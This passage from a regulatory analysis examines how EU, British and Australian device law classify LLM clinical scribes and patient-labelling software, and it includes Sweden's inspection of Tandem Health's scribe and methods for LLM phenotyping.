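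- **Monitoring.** Software that monitors processes in the body is in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if it monitors vital parameters, such as breathing or heart rate, and changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger.
- **Everything else.** All other software is in Class I.

Possible harm plays no part in deciding whether software is a device, but it can put a device in a higher class.

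### Why so little software stays in Class I

The MDCG reads the first part of Rule 11 as generally applying to all software with a medical purpose, because in its view all such software works by providing information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. On this reading, the first part covers even software that only estimates someone's risk of developing a disease. It also covers most monitoring software, so the monitoring part applies only to products that do nothing but monitor.

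Rule 11 leaves little software in Class I. The guidance gives two examples. One is an app that uses body temperature and menstruation dates to tell users whether they are fertile. The other is software that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating. Neither gives a clinician information about a disease. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that virtually no medical device software is in Class I under the current wording, and Osborne Clarke says the rule has put many products in a higher class than expected.

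To choose between the higher classes, the guidance borrows a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. It combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the importance of the software's information to the decision:

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
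|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Non-serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

The MDCG's framework is more lenient than the wording of Rule 11 might suggest. The MDCG asks whether decisions based on wrong information are "reasonably likely" to cause death or serious harm, and its table puts software that only informs clinical management in Class IIa, even for critical patients. Read literally, Rule 11 could put an ordinary scribe in Class IIb or III, because almost any wrong medical information "may" cause death in some circumstances, and scribes' drafts sometimes contain errors that could do serious harm.

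The difference between informing and driving can be hard to see. The MDCG puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for certain patients in Class IIa, because it only informs the treatment of cancer. It puts an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and guides a physician's diagnosis in Class IIb, because it drives clinical management. A maker could reasonably ask why the chemotherapy software is treated as having less influence on a doctor than the heartbeat app.

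These examples give a rough idea of the current classes for the note drafter and chart summariser, assuming that each version is a device:

| Version | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Note drafter without diagnostic features | IIa, though some would argue for I | The note informs later care |
| Note drafter that lists possible diagnoses | Probably IIa | It offers options, like the chemotherapy software |
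| Note drafter that scores depression from the patient's symptoms | IIb | The MDCG classes similar software this way |
| Chart summariser that selects findings relevant to current symptoms | Probably IIa | It informs the clinician's decision |
| Chart summariser that diagnoses acute stroke to guide treatment | III | It diagnoses a critical condition |

The Johner Institute, a consultancy specialising in medical device regulation, disputes the broad reading. It argues that the MDR distinguishes diagnosis and therapy from other purposes such as monitoring, so information for monitoring isn't automatically information for diagnosis. It also thinks that the first part of Rule 11 doesn't apply if the maker intends the information for other kinds of decision, or for no decision at all.

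The structure of Rule 11 gives this argument some support. If nearly all medical software provides information for diagnosis or therapy, it is hard to see why lawmakers wrote separate parts for monitoring and for everything else. The MDCG says the monitoring part keeps software in the same class as hardware that does the same job. That explains the monitoring part, but not why the part for everything else covers so little. Still, a company that relies on the narrower reading may have to defend it to a national authority that follows the guidance.

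### Should a scribe be in Class I or Class IIa?

The case for Class I is that a visit note is administrative. By the time the scribe drafts the note, the clinician has heard the patient, examined them and decided what to do. The note records those decisions and isn't meant to guide them. The clinician also reads and corrects the draft, so no decision depends on the software alone.

This argument may take the scribe outside Rule 11. If the note has no role in diagnosis or treatment, the scribe probably has no medical purpose and so is not a device. To put its scribe in Class I, a maker has to claim a medical purpose that does not involve information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. The speech app has such a purpose because it compensates for a disability, but it is much harder to find one for software that writes notes for doctors.

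Class I is still commercially attractive because the maker can put a CE mark on the product without paying for outside review. The mark may reassure hospitals, and the maker is better prepared if an authority later decides that the product is a device.

The case for Class IIa is that people use notes long after the visit. A specialist, or an emergency doctor who has never met the patient, may read the note before choosing a drug. A drug wrongly listed as the patient's could mislead either doctor. Rule 11 doesn't require the decision to be made immediately or by the clinician who signed the note. A clinician's review also doesn't clearly take the software out of the first part of the rule, since the MDCG's Class IIa examples include software whose suggestions a health professional considers before acting.

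But later use can't by itself make software a device, or software that only replaces paper files would be a device too. A scribe differs from such software because it selects and rewords information, which is also why its device status is debatable.

Class IIa is therefore the safer choice for a scribe that is a device. A manufacturer that wants to avoid notified body review has a better argument that its basic scribe isn't a device than that it belongs in Class I. The question affects products such as the scribe from Tandem Health, a company that Sweden's medical products agency has inspected.

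### What changes between the two classes

Makers of Class I devices still need technical documentation, a quality management system, a clinical evaluation and a plan for following up the device after sale. The main difference from the higher classes is that no independent body has to check this work before the device goes on the market.

| Requirement | Class I software | Class IIa software |
|---|---|---|
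| Assessment before sale | The maker declares that the device conforms | A notified body assesses the quality system and samples technical documentation |
| Certificate | None | Valid for up to five years |
| Clinical evaluation | Required, without outside review before sale | Required, and part of the documentation a notified body may review |
| Surveillance | By national authorities | Also by the notified body, at least once a year |
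| Safety reporting after sale | A report that the maker updates when necessary | A periodic report, updated at least every two years |

Before certifying Class IIa devices, the notified body must examine the documentation of at least one representative device in each category, but not necessarily of every device. A company with several similar scribes might therefore have only one examined at first, while a company with a single scribe can expect a review of that product.

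The time and cost vary with the product and the notified body. When the MDR took effect, the EU had few notified bodies. This caused bottlenecks, and lawmakers repeatedly extended the transition periods, according to a 2026 memo by Sweden's health ministry (Socialdepartementet, *En översyn av det medicintekniska regelverket*). The Commission estimates that its proposed reform would save more than €3 billion a year. But that figure covers many changes and all kinds of devices, so it can't show what a scribe maker would save by staying in Class I.

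The difference probably affects small companies most, since they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of an audit. Sweden's medical products agency notes that about 90% of device companies are small or medium-sized.

### When a device becomes a high-risk AI system

The risk class also affects a product's status under the EU's AI Act. MDCG 2025-6, guidance issued jointly with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, explains that AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act if it meets two conditions: it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the MDR requires a notified body to assess it (MDCG, 2025).

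Class IIa, IIb and III software meets the second condition, but ordinary Class I software doesn't. A Class IIa scribe therefore needs a notified body's review and must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, while a Class I scribe normally has neither obligation. High-risk status under the AI Act doesn't raise a product's class under the MDR.

The guidance also says that devices a hospital makes and uses itself under the MDR's in-house rules are not high-risk under Article 6(1), because no notified body assesses them. If one hospital bought a scribe and another built an equally capable one, only the bought scribe would therefore be a high-risk AI system. The hospital that built its own would still have to meet the MDR's conditions for in-house devices.

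For high-risk devices, the AI Act adds requirements to those of the MDR. The maker has to consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health, and design the system so that people can oversee it and it logs events automatically. The data used for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

The data requirement looks especially hard to meet for an LLM scribe built on another developer's general-purpose model. The scribe's maker can check its own test data but may know little about the text the developer used for training. MDCG 2025-6 doesn't work through this situation. It says companies can get help with data governance from outside firms that offer certified compliance services, but that won't give the maker access to training data the developer keeps secret.

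A maker can keep a single set of technical documentation for the MDR and the AI Act, and add the AI Act's requirements to its existing quality system. The MDR determines the assessment procedure, and its rules on sampling documentation still apply.

The AI Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency duties apply regardless of a device's class, so they cover a Class I scribe too. If software interacts directly with patients, for example, the provider generally has to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A Class I device can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary note-taking.

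An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the high-risk requirements. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement gives makers of Class IIa scribes more time but doesn't by itself change which devices are high-risk. MDCG 2025-6 dates from June 2025, before the Act was amended, so makers need to check whether its answers still hold. A separate proposal, which is not yet law, would make a more fundamental change for medical devices.

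### The Commission's proposal to rewrite Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of EU device law in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, COM(2025) 1023. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, a Commission official explained that one aim was to match the class of software more closely to its clinical risk and avoid putting it in an unnecessarily high class.

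The new Rule 11 would make Class I the default instead of a higher class. This would apply to software for diagnosing, treating, preventing, monitoring, predicting or alleviating a disease, unless its output is for use in a serious or critical situation, according to *Remissvar över europeiska kommissionens förslag till översyn av det medicintekniska regelverket* (2026), a response from TLV, the Swedish agency that decides which medicines and dental care the state subsidises. The rule refers to software intended to confer a clinical benefit, according to *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, by the consultancy deGRANDSON. Class III would be for critical situations in which a wrong output could cause death or irreversible harm, and Class IIb for serious situations with a lower level of risk.

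Lawyers disagree about how much the EU's 2025 proposal would change. In *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, Simmons & Simmons expects Class I to become the normal class, with exceptions for software that informs or drives care in serious or critical situations. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie also expects some software to move down to Class I, which would free its makers from notified body review. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* argues that almost all medical software would stay in Class IIa or above, even software used only in non-serious situations.

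The Class I reading seems stronger because it matches both TLV's summary and the Commission's stated aim. The pessimists could still be nearly right in practice, because if authorities regard most diseases as serious, the exception will cover most software and the new default will matter little.

The main complaint about the draft is that the meaning of "serious" is unclear. TLV supports the reform overall but finds it unclear which diseases or conditions would count as non-serious or non-critical. Baker McKenzie thinks the new criterion leaves too much room for interpretation. COCIR, a trade association for medical technology companies, has similar doubts about "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing", and has proposed simpler wording. The current rule is strict, but its result is usually easy to predict.

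The Commission's proposal would also move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. AI covered by Section A laws has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while only limited parts of the Act apply to AI covered by Section B laws. If the move happens before August 2028, medical devices may never have to meet most of the high-risk requirements under the AI Act itself.

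### Swedish objections and the state of the negotiations

Sweden's medical products agency, Läkemedelsverket, opposes both changes. In *Yttrande över remissen Europeiska kommissionens förslag till översyn av det medicintekniska regelverket* (2026), the agency welcomes the aim of a more predictable and efficient system but rejects the new Rule 11. It warns that the wording could weaken control of medical software, create more work for the authorities that check products already on sale, and make definitions and classification less clear.

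Läkemedelsverket sees a wider shift from checking products before problems occur to reacting afterwards. Notified bodies would no longer sample the documentation of Class IIa and IIb devices during yearly surveillance, and certificates would no longer expire. The agency says a company could then add a new product to an existing certificate without a notified body reviewing its documentation. Gleiss Lutz notes that notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. But the practical difference between Class I and Class IIa would shrink, even for scribes that stayed in Class IIa.

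This objection seems especially relevant to LLM products, because their errors can be hard to notice and their makers may change the underlying model after certification. A system that relies on problems being found after sale needs someone to recognise and report them, but a clinician who finds a wrong dose in a note may correct it without reporting it.

The agency thinks medical devices that contain AI should have to meet requirements equivalent to those of the AI Act. It fears that moving devices to Section B would make it harder to predict which ones are high-risk, because makers and authorities would have to judge each product's function and use under Annex III. They could miss some high-risk systems or fail to notice when a product changes from low to high risk. The present rule, which ties high-risk status to notified body review, is crude but easy to apply once a product has an MDR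 class.

The Swedish government is more positive than its medical products agency. In the February 2026 memo, the health ministry (Socialdepartementet) welcomes the attempt to cut the burden on companies, as long as the law still protects patients. It also notes that the Commission published no full assessment of the effects on society, and that national authorities may get more work. This position was preliminary and written before the two agencies responded.

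The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved its own revisions, which largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* reported that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. The Council, which represents the national governments, must also agree before the reform can become law. Until then, the existing Rule 11 applies.

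The change might not affect every product at once. Under the Commission's draft, a maker and its notified body could agree to keep using the present rules for devices that already have a certificate or are under assessment six months before the new law enters into force.

### The note drafter under the proposed rule

The proposed rule would matter only if the note drafter is a device, and it wouldn't change the reasons for thinking the basic version isn't one. If an authority decided the basic version was a device, the setting in which clinicians use it would matter much more.

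If the maker sells the note drafter only for routine visits to family doctors, it would probably be in Class I on the more common reading of the proposal, whereas the current guidance points to Class IIa. If the maker sells the same software to cancer clinics or emergency departments, its notes would inform care in serious or critical situations. It could be in Class IIa or higher, depending on how authorities interpret "inform" and how much harm an error could do. If the maker sells one version for all these settings, it would probably be in the highest of the possible classes, because the strictest applicable rule decides.

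Makers would therefore have an incentive to describe their scribes as suitable only for routine care. This limit is hard to apply because a doctor often can't tell in advance which visits are routine. A patient who comes in thirsty may turn out to have diabetes, and one with indigestion may be having a heart attack. The scribe will have recorded the whole conversation before anyone knows the situation is serious.

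The reference to clinical benefit also makes it unclear whether the new Rule 11 would cover the note drafter. If Blatti is right that documentation tools provide such a benefit, the rule would apply, with Class I as the starting point. If the drafter's only benefit is to save the doctor time, it might fall outside the rule and would then probably come under Rule 13, which puts all remaining active devices, including software, in Class I. A maker that denied any clinical benefit might therefore get Class I even for a scribe used in an emergency department, although an authority could reply that such a product has no medical purpose and needs no class.

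A panel of suggested diagnoses would be harder to keep in Class I. It clearly informs the doctor's decision, and a useful list of possible causes of chest pain has to include critical ones. The maker could limit the panel to minor conditions such as colds and mild rashes, but omitting dangerous conditions could make the tool more harmful.

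## What regulators decided about real scribe products

In 2026, regulators in three countries took positions on scribes that clinicians already use. Sweden's medical products agency inspected one company's scribe and concluded that Class I was too low for it. Britain's MHRA published guidance that leaves most basic scribes outside device law. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) set almost the same boundary as the MHRA, but found that most of the popular products it examined were probably medical devices.

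### The Swedish inspection of Tandem Health

The Swedish company Tandem Health makes a scribe that listens to a consultation, drafts a structured note and transfers it to the patient's record once the clinician approves it. In a 2025 post listed on its *Nyheter & blogg* page, the company still described the scribe as a Class I device.

Early in 2026, Läkemedelsverket began checking whether companies selling AI scribes in Sweden had qualified and classified them correctly under the MDR. Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026) summarizes the agency's preliminary report on the company and is the public account of those findings. Tandem says the agency confirmed that it could publish them, with the final report expected later in 2026. Tandem also admits that it isn't neutral, because it made the classification error itself and now benefits commercially if customers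 regard Class I scribes as inadequate.

The inspection covered the scribe's intended purpose and actual use, its marketing claims and instructions, parts of its technical file, and its architecture. The inspectors watched a live demonstration and then tested the scribe themselves with simulated consultations, so they could compare Tandem's claims with what the product did. Tandem doesn't say how many consultations they simulated or describe the resulting notes, so its account doesn't show how accurate the scribe is.

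The agency concluded that the scribe belonged in Class IIa at least, and that Class I was "not compatible with EU MDR". Tandem lists four considerations behind this conclusion:

- The scribe provides information, in the form of transcripts, summaries and draft notes, that clinicians use in the patient's continuing care.
- It infers and structures clinical information and doesn't just transcribe.
- Tandem's own risk management file included delayed diagnosis due to misinterpreted information as a risk scenario.
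- What matters is whether later care relies on the output, not whether the clinician makes decisions before or after finishing the note.

In its last point, the agency rejected the main argument for Class I, which is that the clinician has already decided what to do by the time the scribe writes the note. The agency also considered the next doctor who opens the record.

Tandem's risk file listed delayed diagnosis among the risks, which made it hard to argue that the company's software has no influence on clinical decisions. The drawback of relying on such files is that a maker could give inspectors less evidence by writing a less candid one, without making its scribe any safer. The entry is also more relevant to the risk class than to device status, which doesn't depend on the risk of harm.

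According to Tandem, the agency accepted that wrong output from the scribe could have clinical consequences but found that they didn't reach the threshold for a class above IIa. The MDCG asks whether serious harm is reasonably likely, not just possible. Physicians at Davis found potentially serious errors in another scribe's drafts, which might make the decision seem lenient, but nobody had yet corrected those drafts.

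The inspectors called the wrong class a minor nonconformity, because the scribe already had a CE mark and Tandem was preparing to move it to Class IIa. They also made four observations that weren't nonconformities, about how Tandem documented the intended purpose, how it distinguished between its products in material for users, how it used the CE mark, and what its declaration of conformity contained.

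Tandem obtained a Class IIa certificate for the scribe on 21 May 2026, after a notified body assessed it. The agency then recorded that the company had remedied the nonconformity. Tandem Health's *Tandem's AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR Class IIa* also mentions the company's Coding Assistant, which produces diagnosis and procedure codes after a visit and had reached the same class in February.

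### How far the Swedish finding applies to other scribes

Tandem argues that the agency's reasoning applies to AI scribes generally. This argument seems mostly right for scribes whose makers accept that the products are devices. Clinicians rely on almost every visit note in later care, so a competitor would find it hard to explain why its notes are different.

The finding is less helpful for judging a competitor's claim that its scribe isn't a device at all. Tandem had already declared its product a device, so it and the agency disagreed only about the class. The inspection did cover qualification, and Tandem says the agency regards AI documentation assistants as medical devices. But Tandem doesn't explain in its summary what medical purpose the agency found in writing a note. This matters because, on the MDCG's broad reading of Rule 11, a scribe with a medical purpose is almost automatically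 in Class IIa.

The agency's findings about other companies could fill this gap, especially if it inspected simpler scribes. Tandem says that other manufacturers will have received their own findings. The agency announces themed inspections in advance and afterwards publishes what it learned, according to Sjöåker's (2026) slides on its supervision, *Erfarenheter från Läkemedelsverkets tillsyn*.

Tandem's mistake doesn't seem unusual. Sjöåker reports that in 2025 the agency sent written requests for information to 65 makers of medical software and 41 makers of other products, all with devices in Class I under the directive that preceded the MDR. Errors in qualification or classification were among the common faults it found. She doesn't say how many companies made them.

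### Where Britain drew the line

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, initially took a stricter view than the UK device regulator, the MHRA, does now. NHS England's April 2025 guidance treated scribes that summarise consultations as medical devices. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), the MHRA considers a product a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, even if the product is used in a clinic or contains an LLM.

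MHRA gives five examples of products that are not devices:

- a scribe that transcribes the conversation
- a scribe that summarises the conversation
- software that turns the conversation into structured entries for problem lists, medication lists or order sets, and may remind the clinician of missing data
- software that suggests clinical codes matching terms people used in the conversation
- software that drafts a discharge summary or letter, which may include information from the patient's record

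In each example, the clinician reviews the output, and the maker doesn't intend the software to add clinical suggestions of its own. The example about codes is therefore quite narrow. It covers software that offers the matching code when the doctor says "type 2 diabetes", but not software that has to deduce the diagnosis because the patient mentions only thirst and the doctor mentions only a high blood sugar result.

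MHRA also describes four products that are devices. One is a summarising scribe with an optional feature called "generated insights", which suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatment. The maker describes the product as administrative and puts a warning next to the feature, but MHRA disregards these disclaimers because the maker built the feature and promotes it in its sales material.

Another example of a device is an AI agent that saves its transcripts to the record without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. Because the agent also chooses and orders tests, the example doesn't show whether saving unreviewed notes alone would make a scribe a device. But a maker that drops the clinician's review can't rely on any of the five examples of non-devices.

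The third device drafts a report from dictation and test results and recommends diagnoses, with little or no explanation of its reasoning. MHRA mentions that the clinician is meant to rely on this output without reviewing the reasoning. It would still be risky to assume that MHRA would treat a well-explained diagnosis differently, as the United States does, because the agency counts the scribe with generated insights as a device without asking whether the scribe explains them.

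The remaining example is a scribe that only summarises conversations, exactly like one of the non-devices, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes." The MHRA says this claim makes it a device. In the same month, the EU's Court of Justice decided in the case about hospital wristbands that a product also needs a medical function to count as a device. That judgment doesn't bind British courts, so in Britain the maker's claim may still be enough.

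### What British law changes

Great Britain no longer follows the MDR. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still use the classification rules of the older EU directive, which are much less strict for software than the MDR's Rule 11. Rule 10 of the directive puts software that allows "direct diagnosis" in Class IIa, and Rule 12 puts all remaining active devices, including software, in Class I.

The MHRA interprets direct diagnosis fairly broadly, to include making a diagnosis, providing decisive information for one, and claiming to perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. A scribe that estimated the probability of a disease from the consultation would be in Class IIa if clinicians were meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. But an ordinary note doesn't become decisive information just because another doctor may read it later. Even if Tandem's basic note-writing function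 were a device in Britain, its maker would have a better argument for Class I under the old rules than under the MDR.

Advertising that a summarising scribe "guides diagnosis" can therefore make it a medical device. The claim might also put the scribe in Class IIa, because it suggests that the scribe supports a clinician's diagnostic tasks.

The MHRA's guidance applies only to England, Scotland and Wales. The EU's MDR still applies in Northern Ireland, so if the authorities there followed the Swedish reasoning, a scribe that falls outside device law in Liverpool could need a Class IIa certificate in Belfast.

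The guidance also helps answer TORTUS's question at MHRA's February workshop about when documentation becomes decision support. MHRA now draws the line roughly at recommendations or information that go beyond what people discussed or recorded. The note-writing functions of TORTUS's own scribe look administrative by that test, even though the company had declared the product a Class I device. MHRA doesn't name the product.

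If TORTUS or a similar scribe no longer counted as a medical device, hospitals would lose less protection than they might expect, because nobody outside the company has to review a Class I device before sale. But the maker would no longer have legal duties under device law, such as keeping technical documentation. MHRA's guidance does not cover the safe use of non-device scribes, and it refers organisations in England to NHS England's guidance.

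In MHRA's view, an LLM scribe that occasionally invents a diagnosis, or a clinician who misuses it to get one, doesn't "inherently introduce new intended purposes". MHRA still expects the maker to design the scribe to behave consistently with its stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from it. MHRA doesn't say how often a scribe may depart from its stated purpose before that purpose is no longer believable.

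### The Australian review

The TGA reviewed Australia's rules for medical software and AI in 2024. It found the law "largely appropriate" but concluded that scribes needed a separate review, according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. For that review, the agency defined a digital scribe as any health care software that turns clinical conversations or clinicians' dictation into text. It asked suppliers to describe their products in its *Digital Scribes* questionnaire and offered to meet those whose products might be medical devices.

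Answering was voluntary. Medical Forum's *Is there a need for regulation of AI scribes* reports that the agency also looked at public information, developers' materials, users' complaints and experts' views. A health department spokesperson told newsGP, a news site for general practitioners, that the agency gave priority to widely used products (*Little oversight officials air AI scribe worries*).

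The results became public in October 2026. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), the Australian regulator identified about 100 suppliers and received 40 survey responses. It then focused on the 12 most widely used scribes, including products from Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft. Eight had functions likely to meet the definition of a medical device. The regulator needed more information about two, and thought the other two were unlikely to be devices.

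The two-thirds share may not hold for all scribes in Australia, because the agency chose the 12 for their popularity and large suppliers may have added more features than small ones. The agency called the eight products likely devices, which is weaker than a formal decision. Its finding concerns particular functions, so the same product may also contain an ordinary transcription tool. The agency doesn't comment on individual products, so readers can't assume that a named supplier is among the eight.

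It is less certain how many of the eight had approval. In a short commentary, *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, the physician Yesil (2026) writes that no supplier had registered its scribe as a device. Information Age reports only the agency's statement that some suppliers "may not have previously considered" the requirements. An unregistered device isn't necessarily illegal in Australia, because the law exempts some decision support software from registration.

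### Which functions count in Australia

The TGA's current guidance for scribes uses eight examples, nearly all close copies of the MHRA's. It treats transcripts, summaries, structured notes, codes and draft letters as administrative. A scribe counts as a device if it generates insights, is marketed with medical claims or uses agents that order tests.

A TGA official's presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), gives a similar test. A scribe may correct grammar or standardise language, but it becomes a device if it generates a diagnosis, treatment recommendation or prognosis that nobody stated or discussed. If a patient says she is thirsty all the time, writing "polydipsia" would probably count as standardising language, but adding "possible diabetes" would introduce a diagnosis that nobody stated.

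The TGA is stricter than the MHRA about software that reads the patient's existing record. Both agencies allow a scribe to put information from the record into a draft letter, but the TGA says the software must not determine which parts of the record are relevant or give any of the information clinical significance. An LLM that has to fit ten years of notes into a one-page letter can hardly avoid deciding which parts are relevant.

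The TGA's guidance is not entirely consistent on this point. A table in it classes a record summary as administrative if the software doesn't assess clinical significance, and as a device function if the software selects or interprets information "to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions". The chart summariser might fit neither description, because it could select what seems important without making a suggestion. The condition in the letter example, however, suggests that such a product is a device.

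The TGA treats summaries of conversations more leniently than summaries of patient records. It calls summarising a 20-minute visit administrative, even though the scribe also has to decide what is relevant. One possible justification is that the clinician was present at the visit and can notice what the summary leaves out, but may never have read the whole record. The agency doesn't give this reason.

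### What Australian suppliers have to do

A supplier whose scribe counts as a medical device can stop selling it, remove the features that make it one, or apply to include it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods. Removing those features is probably quickest for a company that mainly sells note-writing software.

Software may also qualify for Australia's exemption for decision support. Its only purpose must be to make recommendations to health professionals without replacing their judgement. It can't analyse information from another medical device, and it must show how it generated each recommendation. These conditions resemble the US test for decision support, but software that passes the US test is not a device, whereas exempt software in Australia remains one. Its supplier doesn't have to register it, but must notify the TGA and meet the essential principles, Australia's basic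 requirements for safety and performance.

It is unclear how recommendations can be a scribe's "only purpose" when it also writes notes. The condition probably applies to the recommendation function alone, since the TGA accepts that one scribe can contain both device and non-device functions.

The ban on using information from other devices is also hard to apply to a conversation. A doctor may read a blood pressure aloud, and the scribe's diagnosis panel may then use it. According to Lyrebird Health's *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes*, more detailed TGA guidance bars only the direct processing of images and signals from other devices. A spoken number is not an image or a signal from a device. Lyrebird also notes that this guidance was under review to match amendments taking effect on 1 November 2026, so suppliers need to check the current conditions.

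A supplier that meets those conditions must also explain its output. The TGA found that when scribes recommend diagnoses or treatments, users can't always tell how the software selected or prioritised the information. A panel of diagnoses with no explanation would therefore not qualify for the exemption and would need registration.

The review has also led to enforcement. Tracey Duffy, head of the TGA's product quality division, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency had "moved into compliance action" against organisations that had deployed scribes as devices without seeking approval. In The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she describes products that had expanded beyond their original scope, AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and companies that lacked controls for foreseeable risks. She expected that action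 might follow within 12 months.

The powers of Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) range from warning letters and infringement notices to injunctions, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. Harradine says the agency will focus on voluntary and assisted compliance and escalate if necessary. It isn't planning new legislation for scribes, since Duffy considers the existing rules flexible enough.

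### Why the same function gets different answers

The table compares the reported outcomes for Tandem's products with the British and Australian guidance. The British and Australian columns apply when a clinician reviews the output and the manufacturer makes no medical claims.

| Function | Tandem's products under the MDR | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a note or summary | Device, at least Class IIa | Not a device | Not a device |
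| Suggests codes after a visit | Certified in Class IIa | Not a device if it only matches stated terms | Not a device if it only matches stated terms |
| Drafts a letter using the patient's record | No reported finding | Not a device | Not a device if the software doesn't choose what is relevant |
| Suggests diagnoses nobody mentioned | No reported finding | Device | Device, but possibly exempt from registration |

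The Coding Assistant's certificate is weaker evidence than the inspection of the scribe, because Tandem chose to seek certification, and a notified body's agreement is not the same as an authority requiring it. The product may also do more than match stated terms to codes. Still, the certificate contrasts sharply with US law, which excludes coding for billing from the definition of a device more clearly than any other task.

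Differences in the legal texts explain little of this. The EU, British and Australian definitions of a device all depend on medical purposes such as diagnosis and treatment. The British list leaves out prediction and prognosis, which the EU's includes, although the MHRA mentions both in its examples. Legal differences matter much more for the risk class, where the MDR has Rule 11 and Britain still uses the old directive's rules.

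The regulators differ more in how they treat a document that doctors will use later. According to Tandem Health, the Swedish agency gave great weight to this use. MHRA says that software doesn't have a medical purpose just because the document it produces is clinically useful. It compares scribes to software that reproduces a medical text and to software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts.

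The comparison with reproducing a text is weak, because an LLM's summary doesn't preserve everything in the original. Summarising a meeting is a better comparison, but anyone who thinks a scribe is a device might say the same about software that summarises a meeting on a patient's treatment.

The Swedish reasoning has the opposite problem, because it treats later use of a scribe's notes as a reason to call the scribe a device. The MDCG's treatment of systems that only replace paper files shows that this is a poor reason, although later use is a good reason to put a scribe in Class IIa once it is a device. MHRA's position on device status fits better with the EU court's requirement of a specifically medical purpose.

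Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the products. The Swedish inspectors found that Tandem's scribe made inferences from the consultation. If these included conclusions that nobody had stated, MHRA and the TGA might call the scribe a device too. If they only involved sorting statements under the right headings, the regulators do disagree. Tandem's description mentions both organising and interpreting clinical material, so it could fit either case.

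The MHRA wrote about hypothetical scribes with clearly limited functions, while the TGA examined products that popular suppliers were selling. This difference probably explains why the two agencies leave such different impressions despite applying almost the same test. A British review of the same 12 products might well find a similar number of medical devices, since both countries treat suggesting a diagnosis as a medical device function.

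The British and Australian tests both depend mainly on what the software adds, so they handle omissions poorly. If a scribe drops a patient's chest pain from the note, it has suggested nothing and still counts as administrative, even though the next doctor may make a worse decision. The Swedish approach handles omissions better because it takes into account how later clinicians will rely on the note, and they will rely on an incomplete note just as they would on a complete one.

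## When labelling patients from their records is regulated

A scribe processes one patient's visit at a time and gives its output to the clinician who saw that patient. The research phenotyper and the patient flagger process thousands of records and label each patient. Both use the same model and produce the same labels, so their legal status depends almost entirely on who receives the labels and for what purpose.

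### How an LLM labels patients

Phenotyping starts with a definition of the condition. For example, researchers studying diabetes have to decide whether to include women who had it only during pregnancy, and whether a doctor's suspicion is enough. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, researchers have often turned such definitions into rules that combine diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and other data, and then adapted the rules to each hospital's database. An LLM can work from a definition in ordinary language, but a vague definition will still produce inconsistent labels.

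The software then gathers the relevant notes. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes a system for tracking symptoms and side effects in people who take a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. A keyword filter retrieved 91,453 notes. Telephone calls were the largest source, at 22.7%.

Next, the software gives the model a note and a question. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked about 29 conditions, with a separate prompt for each combination of condition and note. The Rett system sent each note to two LLMs, one in the role of an expert on clinical text and the other a medical specialist, and accepted a label only if both agreed.

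A useful answer includes evidence as well as a label. The models in Mukherjee and colleagues' study quoted passages to support their answers, and the researchers used an automated text search to check that the passages were in the notes. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the label. The software then combines the answers from a patient's notes into one label, or one for each time period.

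Finally, clinicians read a sample of complete charts and compare their conclusions with the labels. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* describes a study of bipolar disorder that checked roughly 200 people out of about 50,000. The study measured the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of labelled patients who have the condition. To find out how many patients the software missed, reviewers also have to read the charts of patients without the label.

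### How accurate the labels are

Sensitivity and specificity also matter. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software finds, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves out.

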